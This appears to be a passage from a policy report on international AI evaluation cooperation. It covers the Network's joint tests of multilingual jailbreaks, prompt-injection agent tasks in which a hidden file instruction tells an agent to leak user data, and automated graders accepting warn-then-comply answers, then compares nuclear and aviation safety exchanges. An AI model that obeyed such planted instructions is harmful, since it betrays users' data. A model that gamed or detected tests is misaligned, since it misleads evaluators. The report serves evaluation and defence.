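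In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, pointed out the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The new name fairly describes what the Network was already doing, since its earlier exercises were also mostly about measurement.

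### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran its pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the model the same two public tests. One consisted of school mathematics problems, and the other was a reading test that included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one.

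| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores differed by more than five points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much reasoning it could write. Singapore's first count had the model getting one problem in ten wrong, and the corrected figure was one in 26, so about three-fifths of the apparent mistakes came from the testing setup.

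The differences in reading were deliberate. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and scored 9.4 F1 points higher than the British team. F1 combines how much of the right answer a model gives with how much of what it gives is right. As with Heron, neither score is wrong, but a government comparing its own score for one model with a foreign score for another could easily mistake better instructions for a better model.

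The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may account for some of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

The Network's second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, addressed that problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Every member except the United States took part in this strand. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model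 into ignoring its rules), and speakers of each language reviewed the answers.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's analysis, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

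Some of the differences came from translation. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Differences in national law also caused problems. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that it had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there.

The larger problem was the automated grader, a third model that scored the answers. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on less than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the grader erred only by accepting answers that the reviewers found unacceptable. The reviewers rejected 111 of the two models' 800 answers, and the grader accepted 59 of those. A government that relied on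 the grader alone would have reported a failure rate of 6.5 per cent instead of the reviewers' 13.9 per cent. The answers that the grader wrongly accepted typically opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Human judgment was also an imperfect standard. The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

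The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a smaller strand on hacking, which Britain led. Members tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one that France had built, with Japanese and Korean translations, and American experts helped with the analysis. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Britain's Inspect software, which saved them much of the reconciling they had to do after the pilot.

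### Agents that handle data, money and code

The third exercise tested agents on tasks that required them to use tools. The European Commission reports that the results came out alongside a Network meeting in Vancouver, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates them to July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues call it the Network's largest exercise so far in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Nine members took part, and the United States was again the only one that did not, although the hacking tests used an American version of one benchmark.

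Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added to the list, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. All the tools were simulated. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group the request was innocent but risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

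On average, a large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks and a small open-weight model passed 23 per cent. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use the tools, so not every failure involved harm. In English, about 30 per cent of innocent tasks ended in a technical failure.

Mixing safety with competence in this way can make a weak agent look safe. The small model scored 8 points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. Translation also introduced faults, because changing a name in a task but not in the matching tool could break the tool.

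Two automated graders did worse than the single grader had on chat answers. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classed the request as innocent. France tried a simpler set of instructions that stated the type of task, which the grader had previously had to infer.

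In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 exercises, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the same settings, one model solved 67.5 per cent of the exercises in the easier set and 10.5 per cent in the harder one. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce hardly helped. Removing a tool had little effect on success because the agents worked around its absence, though this took much more computation. More randomness in the answers made one model perform worse. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their analysis and Model F in their summary, and the analysis is probably right.

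Testers' errors caused some of the failures. One exercise referred to a file by the wrong name, which spoiled four of the ten attempts. A search of the logs found signs of such technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Results also varied by chance, with the same model succeeding in some attempts and failing in others on about half of the easier exercises. In the strand on leaks and fraud, testers ran each task only once, so the result on any single task is not very reliable.

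Singapore and South Korea then jointly ran a more realistic test. It had 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and covered five kinds of data leak (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The two institutes first agreed on the agent's main features. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) explains that they wanted to know whether an agent could do the job correctly and also keep the data safe. Testing for both helps avoid confusing competence with safety.

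### The guidance of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of this experience into written advice, which they completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Their *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers automatically.

An evaluator writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure before looking for a benchmark. When choosing one, the evaluator reads some of the questions by hand. A benchmark is a poor choice if the leading models all score near the top, or if the answers may have leaked into their training data.

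The protocol has to use the same scoring for every model, but it can allow different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This rule would have allowed the American team's longer instructions in the pilot, as long as everyone knew about them.

Evaluators should not tune their prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. This is sound, but it makes the final score less precise. With 156 tasks, as in the agent exercise, it would leave 31 to 47 for the final test, and a score of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 to 18 points either way, compared with 8 points for the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

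During the test, evaluators should start with small trial runs, give the model several attempts at each question, compare the automated grader's scores with human scores on a sample of answers, and keep complete logs. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on. Afterwards, they should look for signs that the model cheated, such as by finding the answers online, or noticed it was being tested. A company that hosts a model may be running a weaker version of it, so evaluators should compare their first results with published scores.

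The guidance recommends that evaluators state their uncertainty. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so 87 right answers would not be enough to show that another model is better. The guidance has no chapter on reporting, but a companion paper, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends disclosing an evaluation's purpose, method, settings and limits, and any conflict of interest.

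The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explicitly excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are the most important tests for weapons and hacking risks. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results.

### Questions the members left open

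The guidance grew out of a shorter text from February 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute listed points of consensus and five open questions. Individual members have since published papers on most of those questions. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises several.

| Open question | What a member has since proposed |
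|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the harm would happen? | The EU's AI Office has written on which risks to test for |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France: ask which decision the test will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should evaluators share, and what should they withhold? | Canada: publish by default, but hold back dangerous details |
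| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: flexible enough for very different tests |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore: build realistic settings and check how the system reached its result |

These are the views of individual members, and the joint guidance still leaves some of the questions open, including whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. That is a serious gap for a country like Kenya, and for the many countries outside the Network whose technical evaluation is weak. The Network plans to work on AI agents next.

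### American and British tests before release

The joint exercises mostly used models already public. The closest two governments have come to testing an unreleased frontier model together was in 2024, when the UK and US AI Safety Institutes had temporary access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists from both institutes tested it and gave Anthropic their findings. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 that December.

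Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, called such work the first real sign of collaboration but doubted it would last. Britain seemed to be moving away from making companies submit their models, and the future of the American institute was uncertain.

The main testing arrangements are now national. American agencies get early access under the June 2026 executive order, which does not provide for sharing results abroad. Britain's institute still tests leading models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and publishes some of its results. The two countries, which are close allies, may well share more in private, but other countries cannot learn from those exchanges.

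### Agreed methods without agreed limits

Evaluation is probably the safety topic that interests the most governments. Both Chinese standards and American policy call for it, and even a country with no frontier developer needs to know whether a foreign model works safely in its own language. The Network has shown that such countries can agree on method, and that doing so is useful because it exposed errors large enough to change a conclusion.

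If all ten members tested Heron using the July guidance, they would probably agree that it solves 22 of the 50 hacking exercises. Its maker had set the threshold for extra safeguards at 15, but one government might prefer 10 and another 30, and the guidance would not help them choose. It also does not oblige anyone to act on the score. In 2025 the Network warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that any tested system was unsafe or fit for release. Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were already available for download before the tests began.

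It is too early to say that the guidance has changed a release decision. In the United States, that decision belongs to the companies. Geopolitechs quotes Bessent as saying in May that "Everything has been voluntary by the companies". The guidance is most likely to have consequences in the EU, because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. A company could use the Network's methods to meet that requirement, and a regulator could use them to challenge a weak test.

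### What China could use

Most of the method is already available to China. The guidance, Inspect and Moonshot are all public, and the prompts from the second exercise, including the Mandarin ones, are on Moonshot's site. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the rules on tuning, logs and graders without permission.

The Canadian paper distinguishes what evaluators can publish from what they should share only with trusted parties, such as the Network's members. Jailbreaking methods that still work belong in the second group. So do questions about weapons or cyberattacks, which even trusted parties should receive only after careful vetting.

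China would also miss the discussions among the institutes' engineers. In the pilot, engineers from the three institutes met every week and read one another's logs, which is how they discovered why their mathematics scores differed. Singapore would not have learned from any published document that its program was misreading answers.

But the United States and China could repeat that pilot almost exactly. Each would test the same open-weight model on the same school mathematics problems, and their engineers would then compare code and logs. Neither side would reveal anything about an unreleased model. The American gain on the reading test shows that good instructions can be useful to a rival, so the two sides might begin with plain ones. This would be a modest start to the exchange on testing that Bessent expects. It also fits the argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite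 Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

China could also contribute Mandarin reviewers. In the second exercise, Australia reviewed the Mandarin answers. In the agent exercise, both automated graders were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. Reviewers in China could help establish whether the graders or the Network's reviewers were the unusual ones.

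### Companies testing each other's models

Companies can also test each other's models without governments. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. A rival developer makes a good tester in some ways, because it knows how to get the most out of a model and has no reason to overlook a fault. The developer that receives the results can also fix the model directly, which a government institute cannot.

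The same rivalry is a reason for caution. A company may choose tests on which its own models do well, and it has no duty to repeat the exercise or publish an embarrassing result. The Canadian rule on conflicts of interest would apply to the whole of such a report. Using the Network's methods would make the results easier to check, but the two companies would still decide what counted as a failure.

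Access would be the main obstacle to joint testing between American and Chinese companies. American companies can already test the leading Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese company would need the developer's permission to test a closed American model, which would be hard to get after the accusations of distillation. A first exchange between companies would therefore be easiest if both sides tested a Chinese model.

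## Past cases of sharing safety know-how: nuclear weapons, nuclear power and aviation

Rivals shared safety know-how long before AI. During the Cold War, the United States explained to the Soviet Union how to lock a nuclear weapon. American scientists later helped Russia and China guard their nuclear material, power companies began inspecting one another's reactors, and countries on bad terms investigated air crashes together. The records are fairly detailed about who shared what, but contain less evidence about whether it made anyone safer.

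### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. A thief or rogue officer who gets hold of the weapon should be unable to use it. The United States described these locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, partly to protect its own cities from an unauthorised Soviet launch.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case in *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of when states can pass safety technology to their rivals. Ding argues that this depends heavily on how complicated the technology is. An engineer who learns that a lock should block the arming circuit until it receives a code can design one without seeing the American version and test it in their own country.

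The more complex a safety technology is, the harder it is to explain in a document. Part of the knowledge is judgment, such as which faults matter and when a test result is misleading, and experts mostly learn this by working together. The knowledge also tends to be more closely tied to secrets. For example, a weapon is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Meeting that requirement depends on how the warhead is built, so teaching someone how to meet it partly means teaching them warhead design. Experts need to know each other for a long time to learn what they can discuss without revealing secrets.

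Nobody can say how much the American disclosure reduced the risk of an unauthorised nuclear detonation, because none has occurred before or since. Accounts such as that of Bucknall and colleagues are good evidence that a state will help an enemy in this way, but little evidence of how much the help achieved.

### A refusal and a broken exchange with China

China asked for help with the same locks (PALs), and the United States refused. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, received the request in 1982 while visiting China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. He took it to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That reading was debatable, because the treaty's ban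 on assistance concerns states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested one in 1964. By 1994, Los Alamos scientists thought Russia might have helped China with locks. If it did, the American refusal delayed the safeguard and left another country to provide it.

Cooperation on guarding nuclear material went better, at least at first. From 1984, Chinese specialists trained at American laboratories in measuring and tracking material that could be used in a bomb. Five had completed long visits by July 1994. They formed the core of China's safeguards system and set up accounting programmes at its first two nuclear power plants.

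Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted to extend this work to China's weapons laboratories. In 1994 he visited a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing and found security practices lax or missing. The State Department approved an exchange that July but limited the first projects to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies oversaw them. The Chinese weapons scientists had hoped for joint research in physics. Hecker argues that the American laboratories lost the close ties they had built with those scientists because the programme was so narrow.

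The exchange peaked in June 1998, when the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to combine technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. Seven months later, a committee of the US House of Representatives completed the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation between the weapons laboratories stopped and has never recovered.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, and judged that this had probably sped up some of its weapons work. But the panel urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might have value for safety. Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

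The attempt to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who then oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the US Energy Department to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the matter, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese side also resented the Cox Report, which had led many people in China to believe that the country's celebrated weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

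Work continued with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive sources. Hecker reports that he saw nuclear security in China change dramatically over some 40 later visits. His account is valuable, but he had proposed the exchange, and China was also taking part in programmes of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Nobody on the American side knows how much of the improvement reached the weapons sites.

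Unofficial contacts have lasted longer than official ones. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered nuclear and radiological terrorism. In July 2026, US and Chinese experts held Track II talks at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

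### Guarding Russian nuclear material

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with an enormous stock of nuclear material and too little money to guard it. American and Russian weapons scientists began working together in 1992. The United States paid for much of the work, under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had sponsored. The scientists could improve fences, detectors and inventories without telling each other how their warheads worked. Hecker says they dealt with each other as peers, which was harder with China because its programme was much less experienced.

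This case left more physical evidence than the others. Almost all the major equipment planned for Russian sites was in place when most of the cooperation ended in 2014, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls security in Russia "dramatically better" than in the 1990s, though with important weaknesses. Both texts argue for more cooperation, but an outsider can count detectors and locked storerooms, which no one can do for Soviet permissive action links (PALs).

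Both governments contributed to the collapse. A new agreement in 2013 had already ended work with the Russian defence ministry. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the US Energy Department suspended several joint civil nuclear projects, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia urges continued cooperation with USA*. The Arms Control Association reported that the House of Representatives passed bills to cut off money for security work in Russia. In December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the department had requested for the coming year.

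That same month, Russian officials told the Americans that most of the joint work was over. Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015) reports that improvements at eight sites remained unfinished, and that Russia was expected to pay for the remaining work itself. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". In October 2016, Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research and ended joint work on converting research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

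Rosatom's terms were similar to General Qian's. In both cases the United States began by helping a weaker country, which later refused to remain in the role of student. Russia kept the equipment and training after the Americans left, so a safety exchange can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. But detectors need maintenance and guards need retraining, and after 2014 American experts could no longer visit Rosatom's sites to check whether either was happening.

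### Reactor operators who inspect each other

Power companies have kept a safety exchange going much longer than governments have. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operators had learned from Chernobyl that an accident at one plant affects all the others, because the public and regulators may turn against nuclear power as a whole.

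WANO's main tool is peer review. A team of experts from other members' plants visits a station, compares its practices with WANO's standards of excellence, and writes a report on strengths and areas for improvement. A follow-up comes after two years and a new review after four, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. WANO also reviews company headquarters, because budget decisions there can affect safety in the control room. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO's members had completed more than 1,000 reviews in 35 years, or nearly 30 a year. The IAEA runs a similar programme for governments, with six to eight missions a year.

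The reports are strictly confidential, so a plant manager doesn't have to hide a weakness from the visitors to keep it out of the newspapers. But confidentiality also removes the pressure of bad publicity, so something else has to make the manager fix the weakness.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear operators' own body, gives its criticism to a company's chief executive in person. It also grades each plant, and the grade affects what the company pays the industry's collective insurer. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. James Ellis, an insider as a former head of INPO, credits its success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support,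 accountability and independence.

### Whether peer review prevented accidents

Nuclear power became safer in the years around WANO's founding. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent after Chernobyl and attributes the fall to additional safety measures worldwide. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the rate had been falling since the 1970s, well before WANO existed. It also describes other improvements in the same period, such as the full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions that operators got after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

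The total therefore doesn't show how much WANO contributed. If incidents fell from ten a year to three, peer review might have prevented one of those seven or five of them. A better test would compare plants that WANO reviewed early with similar plants that it reviewed later, but this is difficult for outsiders because the reports are confidential. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, WANO's own chief executive claimed that its performance indicators had steadily improved and that members were reporting more events. More reporting suggests that members trust the exchange, but it also makes a simple count of reported events misleading.

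However, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that the risk of extremely large losses did not fall in the way that the number of incidents did. The 2011 accident at Fukushima exposed one reason, which is that visitors who are excellent at checking daily operations may never consider what happens when a tsunami floods the backup generators. According to *A stronger need for safety, a stronger need for WANO* (Stricker, 2012), WANO extended its programme to emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of plant design only after the accident.

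Governments also review each other's reports on nuclear safety. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked 32 respondents how well this process works. Thirteen called it very effective at getting countries to describe and acknowledge problems, and another 17 called it somewhat effective. Only eight thought it very effective at making the reports more accurate. These are opinions about a review of written reports. A visiting engineer can see problems that a national report leaves out, such as a badly maintained pump.

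Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested WANO's ability to keep rivals in one organization. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion, WANO moved Ukraine's nuclear power plants from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre (Interfax-Ukraine, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). This let Ukraine remain a member without having to deal with Russian reviewers. WANO's chief executive said that the association would normally have scheduled a review of the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant at once but could not carry it out (World Nuclear News, *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). Because peer review requires access to a plant, it can be unavailable when the plant is in most danger.

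### Civil aviation

Aviation shares safety knowledge more openly than nuclear power does. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, sets standards for its member states. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise their own airlines. These audits check whether a regulator has enough inspectors and the legal power to ground an unsafe airline, but they don't require manufacturers to hand over their designs.

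Rivals work closely together in crash investigations. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Under ICAO's rules, the investigation's sole aim is to prevent accidents, and it must be kept separate from any attempt to assign blame. The people who know the aircraft best, including the manufacturer's engineers, can therefore explain a fault with less fear that their explanation will be used against them, though courts in some countries do use the findings.

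The arrangement worked between the United States and China even when relations were poor. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part in the Chinese inquiry and helped recover flight recorder data at their laboratory in Washington. But three years later China had still not published a final report, so airlines elsewhere could not learn much from the evidence.

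The two countries have also cooperated on training. Since 2004 a joint programme has brought American agencies and aircraft companies together with China's aviation regulator. Boeing gains from making Chinese airlines safer because it wants to sell aircraft in China, and a crash there would hurt its sales everywhere.

China's safety record is now very good. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Ding calls it "remarkable" in both civil aviation and nuclear power, and says that China often leads the world on safety measures. Foreign help may have contributed, but so may new aircraft and a strict regulator. The aviation regulator no longer follows Washington's lead. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China grounded the model two days before the United States did.

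### What the successful exchanges had in common

| Case | What they shared | What they kept back | What changed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US to Soviet Union, early 1960s | Basic design of weapon locks | Warhead designs | Soviet engineers learned the idea | Good on the sharing, weak on the effect |
| US and China, locks, 1982 | Nothing | The lock technology | China may have turned to Russia | Participants' recollections |
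| US and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–99 | Methods of guarding and counting material | Weapons work, most joint physics | Better civilian practice; weapons sites unknown | Mostly one participant's account |
| US and Russia, 1992–2014 | Equipment, money, training | Warhead designs | Much better security at many sites | Fairly good on equipment |
| WANO, since 1989 | Inspections, event reports, performance data | Reports, from outsiders | Fewer incidents, with several possible causes | Weak on WANO's own part |
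| Civil aviation, since 1944 | Standards, audits, crash findings | Most aircraft design data | Safer flying, with several possible causes | Good on methods, weaker on any one cause |

In every exchange that worked, those sharing knowledge expected to suffer from the other side's accidents, and they could share it without revealing what they most wanted to protect. A country can explain how a weapon's lock works without revealing the warhead's design, and a maintenance backlog reveals little about how to build a reactor. One-point safety is much harder to separate from warhead design, which helps to explain why states have shared it less readily.

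Regular contact between experts mattered most where the knowledge was complicated. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from the PAL case and argues that later cooperation on AI may depend on contact now. It also suggests that the United States should avoid technical subjects and start with risk-management protocols or incident reporting. The Chinese laboratory exchange shows a risk in this approach. Officials there also chose the safest subjects, and the scientists whose trust they would later need lost interest or lost touch. A dialogue on AI could begin with protocols and still include the engineers who run the tests.

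Exchanges between governments remained vulnerable to politics despite the contact they involved. An espionage scandal ended the laboratory programme with China less than five years after its approval, before anyone had shown that the programme itself had leaked secrets. The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models could also end an exchange on AI testing. WANO and ICAO have lasted longer, probably because they have many members and permanent staff, and can continue without a new agreement between two governments that have fallen out.

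Finally, somebody has to act on the advice. INPO could put pressure on nuclear plants through their chief executives and insurance premiums, and an aviation regulator can ground an airline. An AI exchange between officials who cannot delay a model's release would lack this kind of leverage.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle for AI than for nuclear power. A Korean power station that sends a reviewer to a French one does not compete with it for customers. Leading AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, so a visitor from a competitor could learn what the next model will do. Aviation is a more encouraging comparison, because Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely and still take part in investigations whose findings the other can read. But they do so under government rules and after a crash that is already public, whereas an AI company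 can often keep a dangerous fault private.

AI methods also age much faster. A review every four years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after about two months. Even WANO has found four years too slow and now collects some 60 performance indicators from its members every quarter, including growth in maintenance backlogs. An AI equivalent might record how long developers take to fix a reported jailbreak, or how often they release a model before testers have finished. These measures would stay useful after a particular test is out of date.

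Procedures stay useful longer than test questions do, which makes them better to share but also more useful to a rival. Hecker concludes that in its dealings with Los Alamos, China was "much more after the 'how' rather than the 'what'". Chinese scientists studied how American laboratories trained people and tied experiments to computer models, and later built something similar themselves. For AI talks, Knight and Singer propose that experts discuss how to run a dangerous test but not what it contains. This limit protects secrets in the short run, but over twenty years the "how" might help a rival more than the contents would. Hecker still considers the exchange with China worthwhile, partly because it gave the Americans an unprecedented look at China's programme.

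The hardest difference is that AI safety work can make a model more capable, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful and a better fence doesn't raise a reactor's output. Some nuclear weapons work was more like AI. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week, but according to a recent history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, its purpose was to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. A later test in the series did demonstrate a safer explosive. Safety and capability were part of the same programme, so a foreign expert who helped with one would have had trouble avoiding the other. Elicitation and much alignment research are more like those tests than like PALs.

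The choice of cases also makes cooperation look easier than it is. Suppose rivals tried to share safety knowledge 20 times and succeeded in 5. If historians wrote about 4 of the successes and only 3 of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 57 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent. Failures are easier to miss because a refusal may leave only a memo, or nothing, while a successful programme leaves buildings, annual reports and veterans who are proud of it. The main source for China's request for locks in 1982 is Agnew's recollection, and a visitor with a worse memory, or less reason to complain about Washington, might have left no record of it.

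## Past cases of warning channels: hotlines, nuclear accidents and computer emergencies

A government can warn a rival that something has gone wrong without explaining how any of its technology works, so a warning reveals less than a lesson in weapon locks or reactor safety. States have therefore set up warning lines even when they shared almost nothing else. Some of these lines worked in a crisis, while on others nobody would take the call even though the equipment worked.

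### What a warning channel needs

When someone used Heron to probe hospital computers abroad, its maker had nobody to call. Besides a telephone number, the hospitals' government needs a named contact on duty who can tell a real warning from a hoax. Both countries also need to agree on how serious an event must be before it is reported. Otherwise, the company and its own government may spend the first few hours arguing about whether to say anything. A fixed message format helps a tired official working from a translation find the start time and source addresses.

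The official who reads the message needs authority to alert the hospitals, or quick access to someone who has it. Regular tests show whether a contact has changed jobs. The sender also needs some protection, because a company that expects its warning to reach newspapers or other hackers will delay sending it.

### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cold War, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegraph. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as saying he could only pray that the messenger carrying them would not stop to chat with a girl.

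The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which American and Soviet negotiators signed eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, set up a teleprinter link between the two capitals by cable, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and had to name an agency to run its end and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum does not list the emergencies in which the link should be used, because the Americans thought it neither necessary nor desirable to specify them all in advance. This works for heads of government, who can judge for themselves when to send a message, but a duty officer would need clearer instructions.

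For almost four years the hotline between Washington and Moscow carried only New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's web page *Hot Line*. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message on 5 June 1967, as war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

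The hotline's equipment worked better than the arrangements for using it. A note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) records that Washington transmitted Johnson's first reply at 8:57 a.m. and Moscow had it by 8:59. But the American terminal turned out to be in the Pentagon, not the White House. When American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, they were told "Comrade Kosygin", and that form of address made the Russians wonder whether Johnson was mocking them. The next day, Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer a ceasefire proposal, a delay that a faster line would not have shortened. In the meantime, the Soviet delegate at the UN agreed to different terms.

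The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson described these exchanges in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* and singled out a message of 8 June as the right way to use the line. Israeli forces had torpedoed an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the ship so that Moscow would not misread the flight. An AI notice could also help prevent a misreading. But on 10 June, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria.

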